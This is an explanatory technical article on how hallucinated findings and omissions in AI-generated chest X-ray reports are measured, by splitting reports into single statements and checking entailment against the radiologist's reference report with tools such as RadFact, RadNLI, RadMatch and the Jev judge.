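# Measuring hallucinated findings in generated radiology reports by checking entailment against the reference report

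## Radiology reports, invented findings and the idea of entailment

In radiology report generation, a machine-learning model drafts the written report on a medical image, most often a chest X-ray. The two main kinds of error in these drafts are reporting findings the patient does not have and omitting findings the patient does have. Researchers usually measure both by comparing the draft (the generated report) with the report a radiologist wrote on the same examination (the reference report). One way to compare them is to break each report into single statements and check whether the other report entails each one, meaning that the statement must be true if the other report is true.

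### What a report contains and what a generator produces

Most radiology reports follow a fixed order. The indication gives the reason for the examination, such as a cough with fever. The technique section records the views and sometimes the patient's position, and the comparison section lists any earlier examinations the radiologist consulted. The findings section describes what the image shows, including normal results and statements that an abnormality is absent, such as "no pneumothorax" (no air between the lung and the chest wall). The impression comes last and gives the radiologist's conclusion.

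Radiologists do not report everything they can see. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) note in *MAIRA-2* that the indication influences what a radiologist mentions, since a report should answer the question that prompted it. A good report can therefore omit a finding that is visible on the image.

Early generators took only images as input. *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as turning one or more images of a patient into a sequence of words. *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation* (Mamdouh, Attia and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical design, in which an image encoder converts the image into numerical features and a language decoder produces the text from them. Some systems also take the patient's history and the indication. MAIRA-2, a chest X-ray report generator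 from Microsoft, requires only the current frontal image but can also take a side view, the previous frontal image with its report, and the indication, technique and comparison sections of the current report. It writes a findings section and, on request, adds boxes that mark where each finding lies on the image. Other systems draft the impression instead.

Judging a generated report requires knowing the model's inputs. If the model received no earlier image, a claim that an effusion has grown is unsupported, even if it is true.

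### Why the radiologist's report became the standard

The main reason is the supply of data. MIMIC-CXR, the public collection on which much of this research rests, holds 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 studies, each with a radiology report. Its official test split alone has 2,347 studies with a findings section, according to *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The Indiana University collection, called IU-Xray or Open-i, is much smaller. Miura and colleagues extracted 3,335 findings sections from it, too few to train a generator, so they used it only for testing. Bannur and colleagues also kept it out of training, to test MAIRA-2 on reports from an unfamiliar source.

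Radiologists had already written these reports in the course of patient care, so they cost the researcher nothing extra. Having a panel of radiologists read thousands of images again would be expensive. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, note more generally that human reference standards for language models take time and money.

In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Kozłowski (2026) re-examined a benchmark of his own and withdrew its performance claims. He also noted a limitation that applies well beyond that benchmark. The source report may omit a visible finding or describe it in uncertain language, so comparing a draft with the report does not directly test whether the draft is right about the image.

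### False findings, omissions and two senses of "hallucination"

Miura and colleagues give an example with both kinds of error. The reference report describes a large pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) on the right, with atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) next to it, and rules out an effusion on the left. R2Gen, a generator from 2020, produced a draft with effusions on both sides and added that the left one "has increased in size and is now moderate in size". The left effusion is a false finding, and the draft omits the atelectasis.

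Many authors would call the left effusion a hallucination, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word. In its broad sense, it covers any false finding. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) defines it as output that is clinically coherent but factually incorrect, and its examples include effusions on normal chest X-rays and a finding on the wrong side of the body. The paper also counts omissions as hallucinations, as does *ReXTrust* (2024), a paper on detecting hallucinations in generated reports.

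In the narrow sense, a hallucination is content with no basis in the input. The standard example is a reference to an earlier examination that the model never received. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, trace such references to the training data. They searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "stable" and "previous" and found at least one of them in 76.3% of the reports. (This somewhat overstates the share of reports with real comparisons, because phrases like "bony change" also match.) A model trained on these reports with only the current image as input learns to write comparisons anyway. Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, deleted training sentences that contained "prior" or "compar",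 and their model then produced fewer references to earlier reports.

R2Gen's left effusion is a hallucination in both senses, since the effusion was not there and the generator had no earlier image from which to judge its growth. Other statements are hallucinations in only one sense. A model may report a shadow at the base of the lung as fluid, which is a hallucination only in the broad sense because the false finding has a basis in the input. It may also write "heart size unchanged" with no earlier image to compare and happen to be right, which is a hallucination only in the narrow sense. Such remarks are common, so the reference report may well contain the same one, and a check against the reference would then pass the statement. The check therefore mainly measures hallucination in the broad sense and can miss unsupported statements that happen to be correct.

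Researchers have not agreed on a definition of hallucination. Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration find no universally recognised definition for medical devices and propose to reserve the word for plausible errors. Whether an error counts then depends on who is looking, because one that fools a patient may be obvious to a doctor. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, write about generated images, not reports. They count only fabricated abnormalities as hallucinations and call the loss of a real lesion an "illusion". Kozłowski gave up the word for his own measurements and used "automated report-label discordance", an accurate but awkward term. "False finding" and "omission" are plainer and leave open how the error came about.

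### Entailed, contradicted, not addressed

An older distinction from research on language generation comes closer to what a text comparison can detect. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a survey of how authors use the term, records the distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Radiology evaluation borrows this division of content into supported, contradicted or neither, but it compares the generated report with the reference report, which the generator never received.

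Two sentences from the instructions for RadFact, the set of scores that Bannur and colleagues published with MAIRA-2, show how the division works. In this example, the reference report contains "There is persistent consolidation in the left lung base" (consolidation is lung tissue in which fluid or other material has replaced the air), and the generated report contains "Left basilar consolidation is present".

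The reference sentence entails the generated one, because if the first is true, the second must be true as well. If the generated sentence were instead "The left lung base is clear", the reference would contradict it, since the two cannot both be true. If it were "Degenerative changes are seen throughout the spine", the reference sentence, which is about the lung, would neither entail nor contradict it. Language inference research calls this third outcome "neutral". *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), which tests one model as a judge, gives the model the three options in everyday words, roughly: same finding, opposite finding, no mention.

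Entailment runs one way. "There is persistent consolidation in the left lung base" entails "left basilar consolidation is present", but the second sentence does not entail the first, because "persistent" implies that the consolidation was there on an earlier date, and it might be new. In general, a detailed statement entails a vaguer one but not the reverse. Sentences can also jointly entail a statement that none of them entails alone. "Bilateral pleural effusions" entails a left effusion and a right effusion, but both are needed to entail "bilateral".

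Checking in one direction is not enough, because the reference report could entail every statement in a draft that made only vague statements about the lungs, and the draft would still be useless. Researchers therefore run the check both ways and borrow two terms from information retrieval. Precision is the share of generated statements that the reference report entails, and it falls when the draft contains a false finding. Recall is the share of reference statements that the generated report entails, and it falls when the draft omits something. In the R2Gen draft, the left effusion lowers precision and the missing atelectasis lowers recall.

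RadFact combines two of the three outcomes, counting a statement as not entailed whether the reference contradicts it or does not address it. If a draft mentions degenerative change in the spine that is visible on the image but that the radiologist saw no reason to report, its score drops as much as it would for an outright error.

### Why matching words, labels or entities falls short

The first metrics used to score generated reports came from machine translation, summarisation and image captioning. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) notes that they were not designed to measure clinical factuality. BLEU and ROUGE, the best known, count the words and short word sequences that two texts share. "There is no left pleural effusion" and "There is a left pleural effusion" share five of their six words but have opposite meanings. "Bilateral effusions" and "effusions on the left and right" mean the same thing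 but share only one word. *RadMatch* (2026) notes that such metrics penalise paraphrase yet miss factual errors.

Miura and colleagues ranked one generator's reports by several scores and compared each ranking with the reports' clinical accuracy, as measured by an automatic labeller. The rank correlation was 0.09 for BLEU, 0.03 for CIDEr, a captioning score, and 0.16 for BERTScore, which compares words by learned similarity of meaning rather than spelling. Their own score, which uses entailment, reached only 0.26. Bannur and colleagues also found that word overlap and entailment could differ. MAIRA-2's ROUGE-L score was 38.4 on MIMIC-CXR but only 27.7 on PadChest, a collection of Spanish reports in English translation, although the share of its sentences that the reference entailed was slightly higher on PadChest, at 57% against 53%. They suspect that word overlap dropped because PadChest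 lacks indication, technique and comparison sections, and they also note its different reporting style, but neither has much to do with whether the findings are correct.

Two later tools compare clinical content instead. CheXbert is a classifier that marks each of 14 observations, such as edema or pleural effusion, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned, and the score measures how far the labels of the two reports agree. It distinguishes "effusion" from "no effusion", but it misses the false left-sided effusion in the R2Gen draft because both reports contain a pleural effusion somewhere and so receive the same label. It also has no label for degenerative change in the spine. RadGraph extracts entities (body parts and observations) and the relations between them, so that each report becomes a small graph, and RadGraph F1 averages the agreement on entities and the agreement on relations.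 This score covers location and many findings outside the 14 labels, but it depends on the accuracy of the extraction model, and Xu and colleagues warn that the original version may overstate agreement in complex cases. Both scores remain in routine use; *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (November 2026) evaluates its generator with both. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (also November 2026) points out that neither determines whether every generated statement has support in the available evidence.

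### From medical inference data to RadFact

Checking statements one by one requires something that can judge entailment in medical language. The first resource for this was MedNLI, a dataset of medical sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, which Romanov and Shivade published in 2018. Miura and colleagues trained a model on its roughly 13,000 training pairs. The model was right on 80.9% of MedNLI's test pairs but on only 53.3% of pairs from chest X-ray reports. When they added 6,000 training pairs drawn from MIMIC-CXR by rule, accuracy on the radiology pairs rose to 77.8%. Their two annotators labelled every radiology test pair in both orders, because one sentence can entail another without the reverse being true. Miura and colleagues then built the model into a score, which they used as a reward in training a report generator.

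The method of splitting a text into small facts came from outside medicine. FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, breaks a long generated text into atomic facts and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. It measures precision but not recall, which is reasonable when the source is an encyclopedia, since nobody expects a short biography to reproduce all of it. Recall matters when the source is a reference report, because the draft is meant to include the same findings.

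RadFact combined the two lines of work in 2024. Bannur and colleagues took FActScore's statement-by-statement check and ran it in both directions between the generated and reference reports, as earlier work in medical summarisation had done. They used a general language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, guided by ten worked examples, instead of an inference model trained on radiology. RadFact therefore needs no fixed list of findings or error types. The model must also cite the sentences that support each verdict, so a reader can trace a low score to particular statements.

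## Splitting a report into single statements

RadFact judges one statement at a time, but a single sentence in a radiology report often contains several findings. The first step is therefore to rewrite each report as a list of sentences with at most one finding each. Bannur and colleagues used GPT-4 for this step and Llama 3 to judge the resulting statements. GPT-4 follows the same rules for the generated report and the reference report, so any content the rules exclude is left out of both lists.

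### RadFact's rules, applied to one report

The instructions ask GPT-4 to extract phrases about objects, findings or anatomy visible on a chest X-ray, or about their absence. They add six rules:

- Split any sentence that describes several findings.
- Leave out clinical speculation and interpretation, such as "highly suggestive of pneumonia".
- Leave out recommendations, such as advice to order a CT scan.
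- Leave out remarks on technical quality. The example given is low lung volumes, which often mean that the patient did not breathe in fully.
- Keep mentions of change, such as an effusion that has grown, because change is visible when one compares two X-rays.
- Process neighbouring sentences together if one makes no sense without the other.

The last rule matters because no judge could check a sentence like "It has increased since yesterday" on its own.

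One of the worked examples in GPT-4's instructions is a complete short report. The table gives it in condensed form.

| Sentence in the report | Statements after rewriting |
|---|---|
| X-rays taken upright and from the side | (none) |
| Diffuse opacities around the bronchi and vessels, which may indicate bronchopneumonia | Diffuse opacities around the bronchi and vessels |
| No lobar consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax | No lobar consolidation; no effusion; no pneumothorax |
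| Heart and mediastinum normal in outline, bones intact | Heart and mediastinum normal in outline; bones intact |
| No free air below the right diaphragm | No free air below the right diaphragm |

Splitting turns the report's five sentences into seven statements. It drops the first sentence, which describes how the images were taken and reports no findings. The second sentence loses its diagnosis, bronchopneumonia (an infection that starts around the small airways), and keeps only the opacities that prompted it. Six of the seven statements report normal or negative findings.

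The rules make more sense given that Bannur and colleagues also used this rewriting to prepare training data for reports with boxes drawn on the image. The instructions' stated aim is to extract things that can be located on the X-ray or confirmed absent. An annotator can draw a box around an opacity, but whether it is pneumonia depends partly on information outside the image, such as whether the patient has a fever.

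### What the rewriting loses

To measure the losses, Bannur and colleagues ran CheXbert, the 14-label classifier, on the reports in the MIMIC-CXR validation set before and after rewriting them. Recall, the share of findings marked in the original that were still marked after rewriting, was 96.2% for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and 91.2% for atelectasis, but only 3.4% for pneumonia (95% interval 1.2% to 6.7%). Specificity was above 97% for every label, so the rewriting seldom adds a finding, and its errors are almost all deletions.

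Bannur and colleagues expected this because pneumonia is an interpretation of other findings, and radiologists often introduce it with speculative wording, which GPT-4 was instructed to remove. However, they counted uncertain labels as negative in this comparison, so the 3.4% covers only reports in which CheXbert marked pneumonia as present, not just possible. CheXbert may still have marked pneumonia as present in some reports that hedged.

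The rules can therefore remove an invented diagnosis before it is checked. Suppose the reference report contains "left basal opacity, likely atelectasis" and the draft contains "left basal opacity, suggesting pneumonia". Under the rules, both become "left basal opacity". Each report then entails the other's only statement, so precision and recall are both 100%, even though a doctor might treat the patient for an infection because of the draft. The same deletion hides an omission if the radiologist suggested pneumonia and the draft did not.

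MAIRA-2 does add such interpretations. It described one patient's uncoiled aorta (one that has lengthened and unfolded with age) as "compatible with hypertension", a remark missing from the reference. The remark stayed in because the draft was already a list of single findings with boxes and needed no rewriting. In an ordinary narrative report, the rule against interpretation would have removed the remark.

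The rule is reasonable if an image cannot settle whether a patient has pneumonia, since a score that compares descriptions of images may do better to ignore the question. But a high logical precision is then evidence against invented observations and very little evidence about invented diagnoses. Other splitters make the opposite choice. The instructions in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* require words such as "possible" and "cannot exclude" to stay exactly as written, and *RadMatch* does the same with "likely" and "suspicious for". Either splitter would pass the suspected bronchopneumonia to the judge.

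### How the split changes the score

Precision is the share of a draft's statements that the reference entails, so it depends on what counts as one statement. For example, a draft might say "no effusion or pneumothorax" and "left rib fracture", while the reference also rules out effusion and pneumothorax but describes the ribs as intact. The fracture is the only false finding. If the negative sentence counts as one statement, one of two statements is entailed and precision is 50%. If it counts as two, two of three are entailed and precision is 67%. A third negative in that sentence, also entailed and counted separately, would raise precision to 75%, although the draft would still contain one false finding.

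Splitting a false finding into more statements lowers precision. Suppose the draft reports nonexistent fractures of the left fourth to seventh ribs, along with two correct negatives. Precision is 67% if the fractures count as one statement and 33% if each rib gets its own. Recall similarly depends on how finely the splitter divides the reference report.

The size of the unit also determines how much credit a partly correct sentence gets. If the patient has an effusion but no pneumothorax, "no effusion or pneumothorax" is false as a whole and gets no credit. If the sentence is split in two, only the statement about pneumothorax gets credit, which is closer to how a radiologist would correct the draft.

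The best argument for splitting is that reports with the same meaning are then scored alike, however their sentences are divided. One generator may write "No effusion. No pneumothorax." and another may put both statements into one sentence, and a metric that scored the sentences as written would treat the two drafts differently. Splitting removes this difference only if the splitter is consistent, and it does not make precision figures comparable between metrics that split by different rules.

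A count of errors, unlike a share, does not change when correct negatives are split more finely, but it still rises when the splitter divides the error itself. The *RadMatch* paper examines the 20 report pairs on which its metric's count of significant errors differed most from that of radiologists, and uses a language model to label the main cause of each disagreement. RadMatch had counted too many errors in 11 pairs, and in four of those the cause given was that it had split one clinical judgement into several findings.

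### Sentences, facts and structured findings

The simplest unit is the sentence as the radiologist wrote it. An ordinary text-processing tool can find sentence boundaries with very little computation, which avoids using a language model that might drop or alter text. However, as just described, a sentence with three findings receives a single verdict.

Messina, Vidal and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting and Encoding*, find the relevant sections of a report and divide them into sentences, then go a step further and have a language model list the short facts in each one. ChatGPT did this well, but running it on all of MIMIC-CXR would have been too expensive, so they ran it on a selected subset and trained a smaller model, T5, to imitate the results.

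Their examples show why radiology prose needs splitting and how splitting can go wrong. One long sentence describes a line (a catheter or tube) running over the tracheal cannula, into the airway, towards the right bronchus and on into the mediastinum. It becomes four facts, each beginning with "line", and nothing in them shows that they concern the same line. Another passage records a phone call to the referring physician and ends with the view that a faintly visible feeding tube "could be recognized". The extracted fact, "faintly visible NG tube", omits the phone call, which doesn't matter, but it also omits the doubt about whether the tube was recognisable.

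Messina and colleagues compare these facts by similarity rather than entailment. Their encoder, CXRFE, turns each fact into a list of 128 numbers, trained so that facts with similar meanings lie close together. To score a draft, they find the most similar fact in the other report for each fact in one report, and average these similarities. They repeat this in the other direction and take the mean of the two averages. The two averages resemble precision and recall, but similarity is symmetrical, unlike entailment. The method also matches each fact to only one other, so "left effusion" and "right effusion" cannot together match "bilateral effusions".

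*RadMatch* keeps the most information. Its unit is the smallest piece of a report that could have a clinical consequence, and a language model fills in a record for each one. The record holds the text of the finding and these fields:

- status: normal or abnormal
- laterality: left, right, bilateral or none
- comparison with earlier images: stable, improving, worsening, new, resolved or none
- measurements, each with a value, a unit and a category such as size or count
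- clinical significance: critical, urgent, notable or routine

If the findings section mentions a 4 mm nodule in the right upper lobe and the impression adds that the nodule is stable, RadMatch merges the two into one record: abnormal, right, stable, 4 mm. If a nodule has shrunk from 8 mm to 5 mm, the record contains only the current size and the word "improving". Because the details are in separate fields, later steps can distinguish a wrong side from a wrong size, whereas RadFact gives the whole statement a single verdict.

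RadMatch also has far more detailed rules on what counts as one finding. "No pleural or pericardial effusion" becomes two findings because it concerns two organs. "No enlarged mediastinal, hilar or axillary lymph nodes" stays as one, as do fractures of several neighbouring ribs. An effusion and the collapsed lung it compresses are also one finding. The R2Gen draft described earlier omitted the atelectasis next to a right-sided effusion. RadFact counts the atelectasis as a separate statement, so omitting it lowers recall, whereas under RadMatch's rule it could be a missing detail of a finding that the draft did report. The two methods also differ on low lung volumes, which RadFact discards as a technical remark and RadMatch lists among its examples of findings that affect both lungs.

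Neither treatment is obviously wrong, because radiologists have no official unit of finding. The length of the rule book mostly reflects how many such decisions a splitter has to make. RadMatch reduces the effect of these decisions by letting several findings match one, so a draft's separate left and right effusions can match the reference's "bilateral effusions". RadFact's judge can also combine sentences as evidence. However, the number of statements or findings still affects both scores.

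### Does finer splitting improve agreement with radiologists?

*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (September 2026) scored the same report pairs twice, once with plain sentences and once with atomic findings that a small language model had extracted. It then compared each set of scores with radiologists' error counts using Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that runs from -1 to 1.

Using sentences instead of atomic findings lowered the correlation by 0.014 from 0.582 on RadEvalX (100 report pairs) and by 0.015 from 0.397 on RadEvalExpert (624 pairs). The 95% intervals for these changes, -0.086 to +0.057 and -0.051 to +0.018, both include zero. The estimated effect is small, but the wider interval on RadEvalX does not rule out a moderate loss.

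The test is limited as evidence about RadFact for two reasons. It used a version of the Jev judge that answers seven questions about each statement, not the simpler one-question version that is recommended. It also used a score that adds up discrepancies without dividing by the number of statements. The rib fracture arithmetic applies to scores that are shares of statements, and the test did not measure how much splitting affects those scores.

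*RadMatch* reports a similar result from a test without splitting, in which the same language model was given both reports and asked for the number of significant errors in a single call. Its answers agreed with radiologists about as well as RadMatch's own counts did, with correlations of 0.81 for the single call and 0.79 for RadMatch on one chest X-ray dataset, and 0.56 and 0.52 on another. *RadMatch* argues that splitting adds a count that people can check and explain. That seems right, and it is a good enough reason to split, since a bare error count doesn't show a developer which sentence to fix. However, extraction took 4.7 of the 7.2 seconds that RadMatch needed for an average pair of short chest X-ray reports.

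### Reports that contradict themselves

When a report is split into single statements, each statement is checked without regard to the others. Suppose a draft contains both "no pneumothorax" and "small left apical pneumothorax", and the reference contains "no pneumothorax". RadFact labels the first statement entailed and the second not entailed, so precision is 50%. Precision would also be 50% if the second statement had been an invented effusion, so the score does not show that the draft contradicts itself.

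Recall does not expose the contradiction either. The judge receives the entire draft but only checks whether "no pneumothorax" follows from it, and the draft contains that sentence. If the reference never mentions pneumothorax, RadFact counts both of the draft's statements about it as not entailed, although one of them must be true.

Bannur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which also applies to contradictions in the reference report. It became apparent when a thoracic radiologist reviewed twenty of MAIRA-2's drafts and found that some were internally inconsistent. A reader would notice such a conflict at once, but detecting it automatically requires also comparing the statements within a report with each other. *RadMatch*'s instructions allow the model to merge repeated findings only if they agree on whether the abnormality is present, so "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" in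 the same report remain separate records, and a person checking the score can see both.

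## Deciding whether a statement is entailed

Once both reports are lists of statements, the judge compares each statement with the other report. In inference research, the premise is the text assumed to be true, and the hypothesis is the statement being tested. Logical precision takes the premise from the reference report and the hypothesis from the draft, and logical recall reverses this. Judges differ in how much of the other report they use and in what they return, and either difference can change the verdict.

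### A small model trained on radiology sentences

Miura and colleagues labelled their 6,000 radiology training pairs with six rules instead of by hand. The rules use a similarity score, a negation detector and a program that picks out the body parts and observations in each sentence.

| Label | Rule in outline | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Similar sentences; hypothesis adds no entity | Heart mildly enlarged | Heart again mild-to-moderately enlarged |
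| Neutral | Similar sentences; hypothesis adds an entity | No edema or consolidation | No consolidation, effusion or edema |
| Neutral | Same entities, opposite modifiers | New small left effusion | Small right effusion, worse |
| Neutral | Same types of entity, but different ones | Atelectasis in both lower lobes | Heart moderately enlarged |
| Neutral | Same entities, keywords from different groups | Normal heart outline | Heart outline unchanged |
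| Contradiction | Overlapping entities, one sentence negated | Small bilateral effusions | No effusions |

The entailment and contradiction rules supplied 2,000 pairs each, and the neutral rules 500 each. Miura and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on these pairs.

The labels are approximate. In the first row, a mildly enlarged heart does not entail a mildly to moderately enlarged one, and "again" implies an earlier finding that is not in the premise. A model trained on many such pairs will probably learn a looser relation than entailment, something like "similar meaning and no new finding".

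The test pairs needed better labels. Random pairs of radiology sentences are nearly all neutral, so Miura and colleagues picked 480 fairly similar pairs, spread evenly over the three labels as predicted by an existing model. Two annotators, a medical expert and a language-processing expert, labelled each pair in both orders and settled disagreements with a third person. This gave 960 pairs, half of which became the test set. On this test set, the radiology training pairs raised accuracy from 53.3% to 77.8%. More than one verdict in five was still wrong, although the selection made these pairs harder than random ones.

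Even the expert labels are open to argument. One of the four sample entries for the *RadNLI* dataset (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs the premise "No pleural effusions or pneumothorax" with the hypothesis "Previously seen pneumothorax is no longer visualized" and labels the pair as entailment. But the premise only rules out a current pneumothorax, and does not establish that the patient ever had one. A judge that followed this label would accept an invented reference to an earlier examination.

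*Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology* (Liu, Hyland and colleagues, 2023) later evaluated GPT-4 on the test set, asking it to reason before answering. GPT-4 reached a macro F1 of 89.3, against 79.8 for the best earlier radiology model. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results over the three labels. GPT-4 scored 78.9 on pairs that require radiology knowledge and 93.5 on the rest.

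Liu and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's 45 errors. In 13, GPT-4 applied entailment incorrectly, for example by requiring the statements to be paraphrases or by testing entailment in the wrong direction. Another 14 errors came from gaps in radiology knowledge. In one example, it took normal blood vessels in the lungs as proof that there was no pulmonary edema. In the remaining 18, they thought GPT-4 was arguably right and the label wrong. If so, a perfect judge would score only about 96% on this test.

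### Why one sentence is not enough

The trained model takes a single sentence as its premise. Miura and colleagues use the sentence from the other report that is most similar to the hypothesis and ignore the rest.

Checking a generated statement against only one retrieved reference statement fails for "bilateral pleural effusions" if the reference report lists the left and right effusions separately. Neither reference statement entails the generated one by itself, so the correct verdict on the pair is neutral, and a true statement counts as unsupported. A more accurate model would not fix this, because it would still receive only one of the two reference statements.

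*Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (Thomas, Varma and colleagues, 2025) still uses this design to label about 200,000 sentences for training a hallucination detector. A generated sentence was labelled correct if at least one reference sentence entailed it, according to a RadNLI model, and hallucinated otherwise. This is better than checking only the most similar sentence, but the "bilateral" statement would still be labelled hallucinated. The RadNLI model was right on 80.0% of the RadNLI test pairs. The most accurate version of the detector agreed with the automatic labels 75.2% of the time, and some of the disagreements may come from errors in the labels.

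### RadFact's prompted language model

RadFact avoids the problem by giving the judge the entire list of statements from the other report. For each statement under test, Bannur and colleagues send a general language model:

1. an instruction to assess whether a statement about a chest X-ray is true, given a reference report
2. ten worked examples
3. all the statements of the other report, followed by the one to be checked

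The model writes the statement, then the sentences that serve as evidence, and finally the verdict, either "entailment" or "not_entailment". For the statement "bilateral pleural effusions", the evidence would be the sentences reporting the left and right effusions.

Bannur and colleagues found that asking for evidence before the verdict improved performance. A language model produces its answer from left to right, so the verdict can depend on the sentences the model has just copied out as evidence. If the verdict came first, the evidence could only justify it after the fact.

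RadFact's judge labels each statement as either entailed or not entailed, so it does not have to decide whether an unsupported statement also contradicts the reference report. In one sample query, the reference report describes a heart of borderline size, no sign of heart failure, no infiltrate and a clearly visible diaphragm. The statement to check is that a new abnormal density fills most of the right side of the chest. "No infiltrate" may or may not contradict this, since the density might be fluid outside the lung, but the statement is not entailed either way.

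The ten examples strongly affect how strict the judge is. They come from a private collection of US reports, and each pairs two reports that are similar but not identical. Microsoft's developers explain in the *RadFact* documentation that they labelled the examples with a consultant radiologist and that some labels could be contested, because people differ on how strictly to read certain concepts.

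In 2024, Llama 3 70B gave the right verdict 92.0% of the time and GPT-4 93.2%. Bannur and colleagues chose Llama 3 because it is open and took about 17 seconds per report, compared with GPT-4's 27. These accuracies are not comparable with the 77.8% on RadNLI, which has three outcomes instead of two. On RadNLI, labeling a statement as contradicted when the reference doesn't mention it is an error, but with two outcomes both cases count as not entailed.

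By the standards of the field, 92% is good. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 13 studies that measured how often a language-model judge agreed with experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. But raw agreement can overstate how good a judge is. If 70% of statements are entailed, a judge that always answers "entailed" is right 70% of the time. One study in the review had 80% agreement, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59.

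The accuracy figures apply only to the models that Bannur and colleagues tested. Microsoft supplies a set of test examples and advises running them before using a different model. If a query fails, for instance because the server times out, the software records the statement as not entailed, which lowers the score as a false finding would. The software reports the number of failed queries, which is worth checking before trusting a low score.

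### A judge that returns three probabilities

Jev is a commercial model that answers a question by giving a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Its developer, TypeSafe AI, announced it on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). A week later, *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* tested it as a judge. Like RadFact, this method supplies the whole opposite report. The question is whether the report supports the claim, and the answers are:

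- supported: the same finding, with compatible presence, location and severity
- contradicted: the opposite, or the same finding with incompatible presence, side or severity
- not addressed: no mention of the finding

In one constructed example, the reference report reads "Left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." Jev classified "No pleural effusion" as contradicted, "No pneumothorax" as supported and "Enlarged heart" as not addressed, each with a probability of 1.00.

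Jev's definitions do not quite match entailment. A reference that mentions an effusion is compatible with a draft that mentions a small effusion, but it does not entail "small". A judge that follows the definitions literally could therefore accept the invented detail. The definitions also treat a left effusion in one report and a right effusion in the other as a contradiction, whereas Miura and colleagues treat them as neutral. The neutral label is logically correct, since a patient can have both. RadFact would label the claim not entailed in either case, so the disagreement affects only methods that distinguish contradicted claims from claims the reference does not address.

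The same statements were also given to an open inference model, a version of DeBERTa trained on general text. With identical scoring, Jev's results agreed better with radiologists' error counts than DeBERTa's did. Part of that advantage may come from input length, because the open model reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

### Can the judge find errors that someone has planted?

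Radiologists' error counts apply to whole reports, so they do not show which verdicts were wrong. *ReXErr* (2024) allows a more direct test. It deliberately inserted errors into MIMIC-CXR reports, with radiologists helping to make them resemble the errors of both AI systems and people. The seven-question version of Jev checked 8,723 altered sentences and 10,790 unchanged ones, each against its complete original report. A good judge should find support for the unchanged sentences and not for the altered ones. The sentences were not split into single findings first.

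The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered sentence gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last column below shows how many altered sentences Jev caught at an error probability cut-off of 50%.

| Inserted error | Altered sentences | AUROC | Caught at 50% |
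|---|---|---|---|
| Added medical device | 910 | 0.989 | 94.5% |
| Changed location | 950 | 0.984 | 89.5% |
| False negation | 1,398 | 0.977 | 91.9% |
| Changed severity | 849 | 0.975 | 84.9% |
| False prediction | 2,059 | 0.947 | 84.4% |
| Changed device name | 414 | 0.923 | 66.9% |
| Homophone | 127 | 0.648 | 9.5% |
| Typo | 1,131 | 0.562 | 2.9% |
| Repetition | 380 | 0.485 | 0.3% |

Jev detected false negations well, with an AUROC of 0.977, and changed locations slightly better, with 0.984. A false negation reports a finding as absent when it is present. Jev almost never flagged typos or repetitions. This is mostly desirable here, because a misspelt or repeated finding is still true, though a typo occasionally changes the meaning.

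Despite its high AUROC values, Jev missed about 900 of 7,085 altered sentences (13%) at a fixed cut-off. These sentences cover all eight kinds of factual error, including two that the table omits, smaller edits to measurements and to device positions. The open model did nearly as well as Jev on factual errors, with an AUROC of 0.961 against 0.968. It did slightly better than Jev when typos, homophones and repetitions were included, because it was more sensitive to them.

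Reports with planted errors are probably easier to judge than real drafts. An unchanged sentence appears word for word in the original report, so Jev can accept it without understanding paraphrase, whereas a real generator words findings in its own way. The test even excluded 346 neutral rewrites. *CorBenchX* (2025) criticises ReXErr for inserting exactly three errors into every report, which does not match how real errors occur. The results are good evidence that Jev notices a reversed or relocated finding, but weak evidence on how often it rejects a correct statement in unfamiliar words.

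A smaller test used 131 constructed cases of negation, uncertainty and clinical detail. Jev got 125 right, or 129 after the researchers corrected some of their own labels and simplified one claim. One of the two remaining failures involved a double negative. In the other, Jev judged a claim about a fractured femur to be "contradicted" by a chest report containing "No acute osseous abnormality", although a chest X-ray does not show the femur.

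### Calibration and repeatability

A model's output can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of sentences given a 20% chance of error do contain one. Calibration is usually measured by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between the predicted and actual error rates, weighted by bin size. With ten bins, the average gap on the ReXErr sentences was 0.119 for Jev and 0.105 for the open model.

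Jev was overconfident when it approved sentences. It gave the 12,377 sentences in the lowest bin an average error probability of 0.4%, yet 16.7% of them, or about 2,070, had been altered. Many of these alterations were typos, homophones and repetitions, which it seems unfair to count against a model meant to check facts. But the whole test contained only 1,638 such edits, so at least 430 of the altered sentences in that bin contained factual changes.

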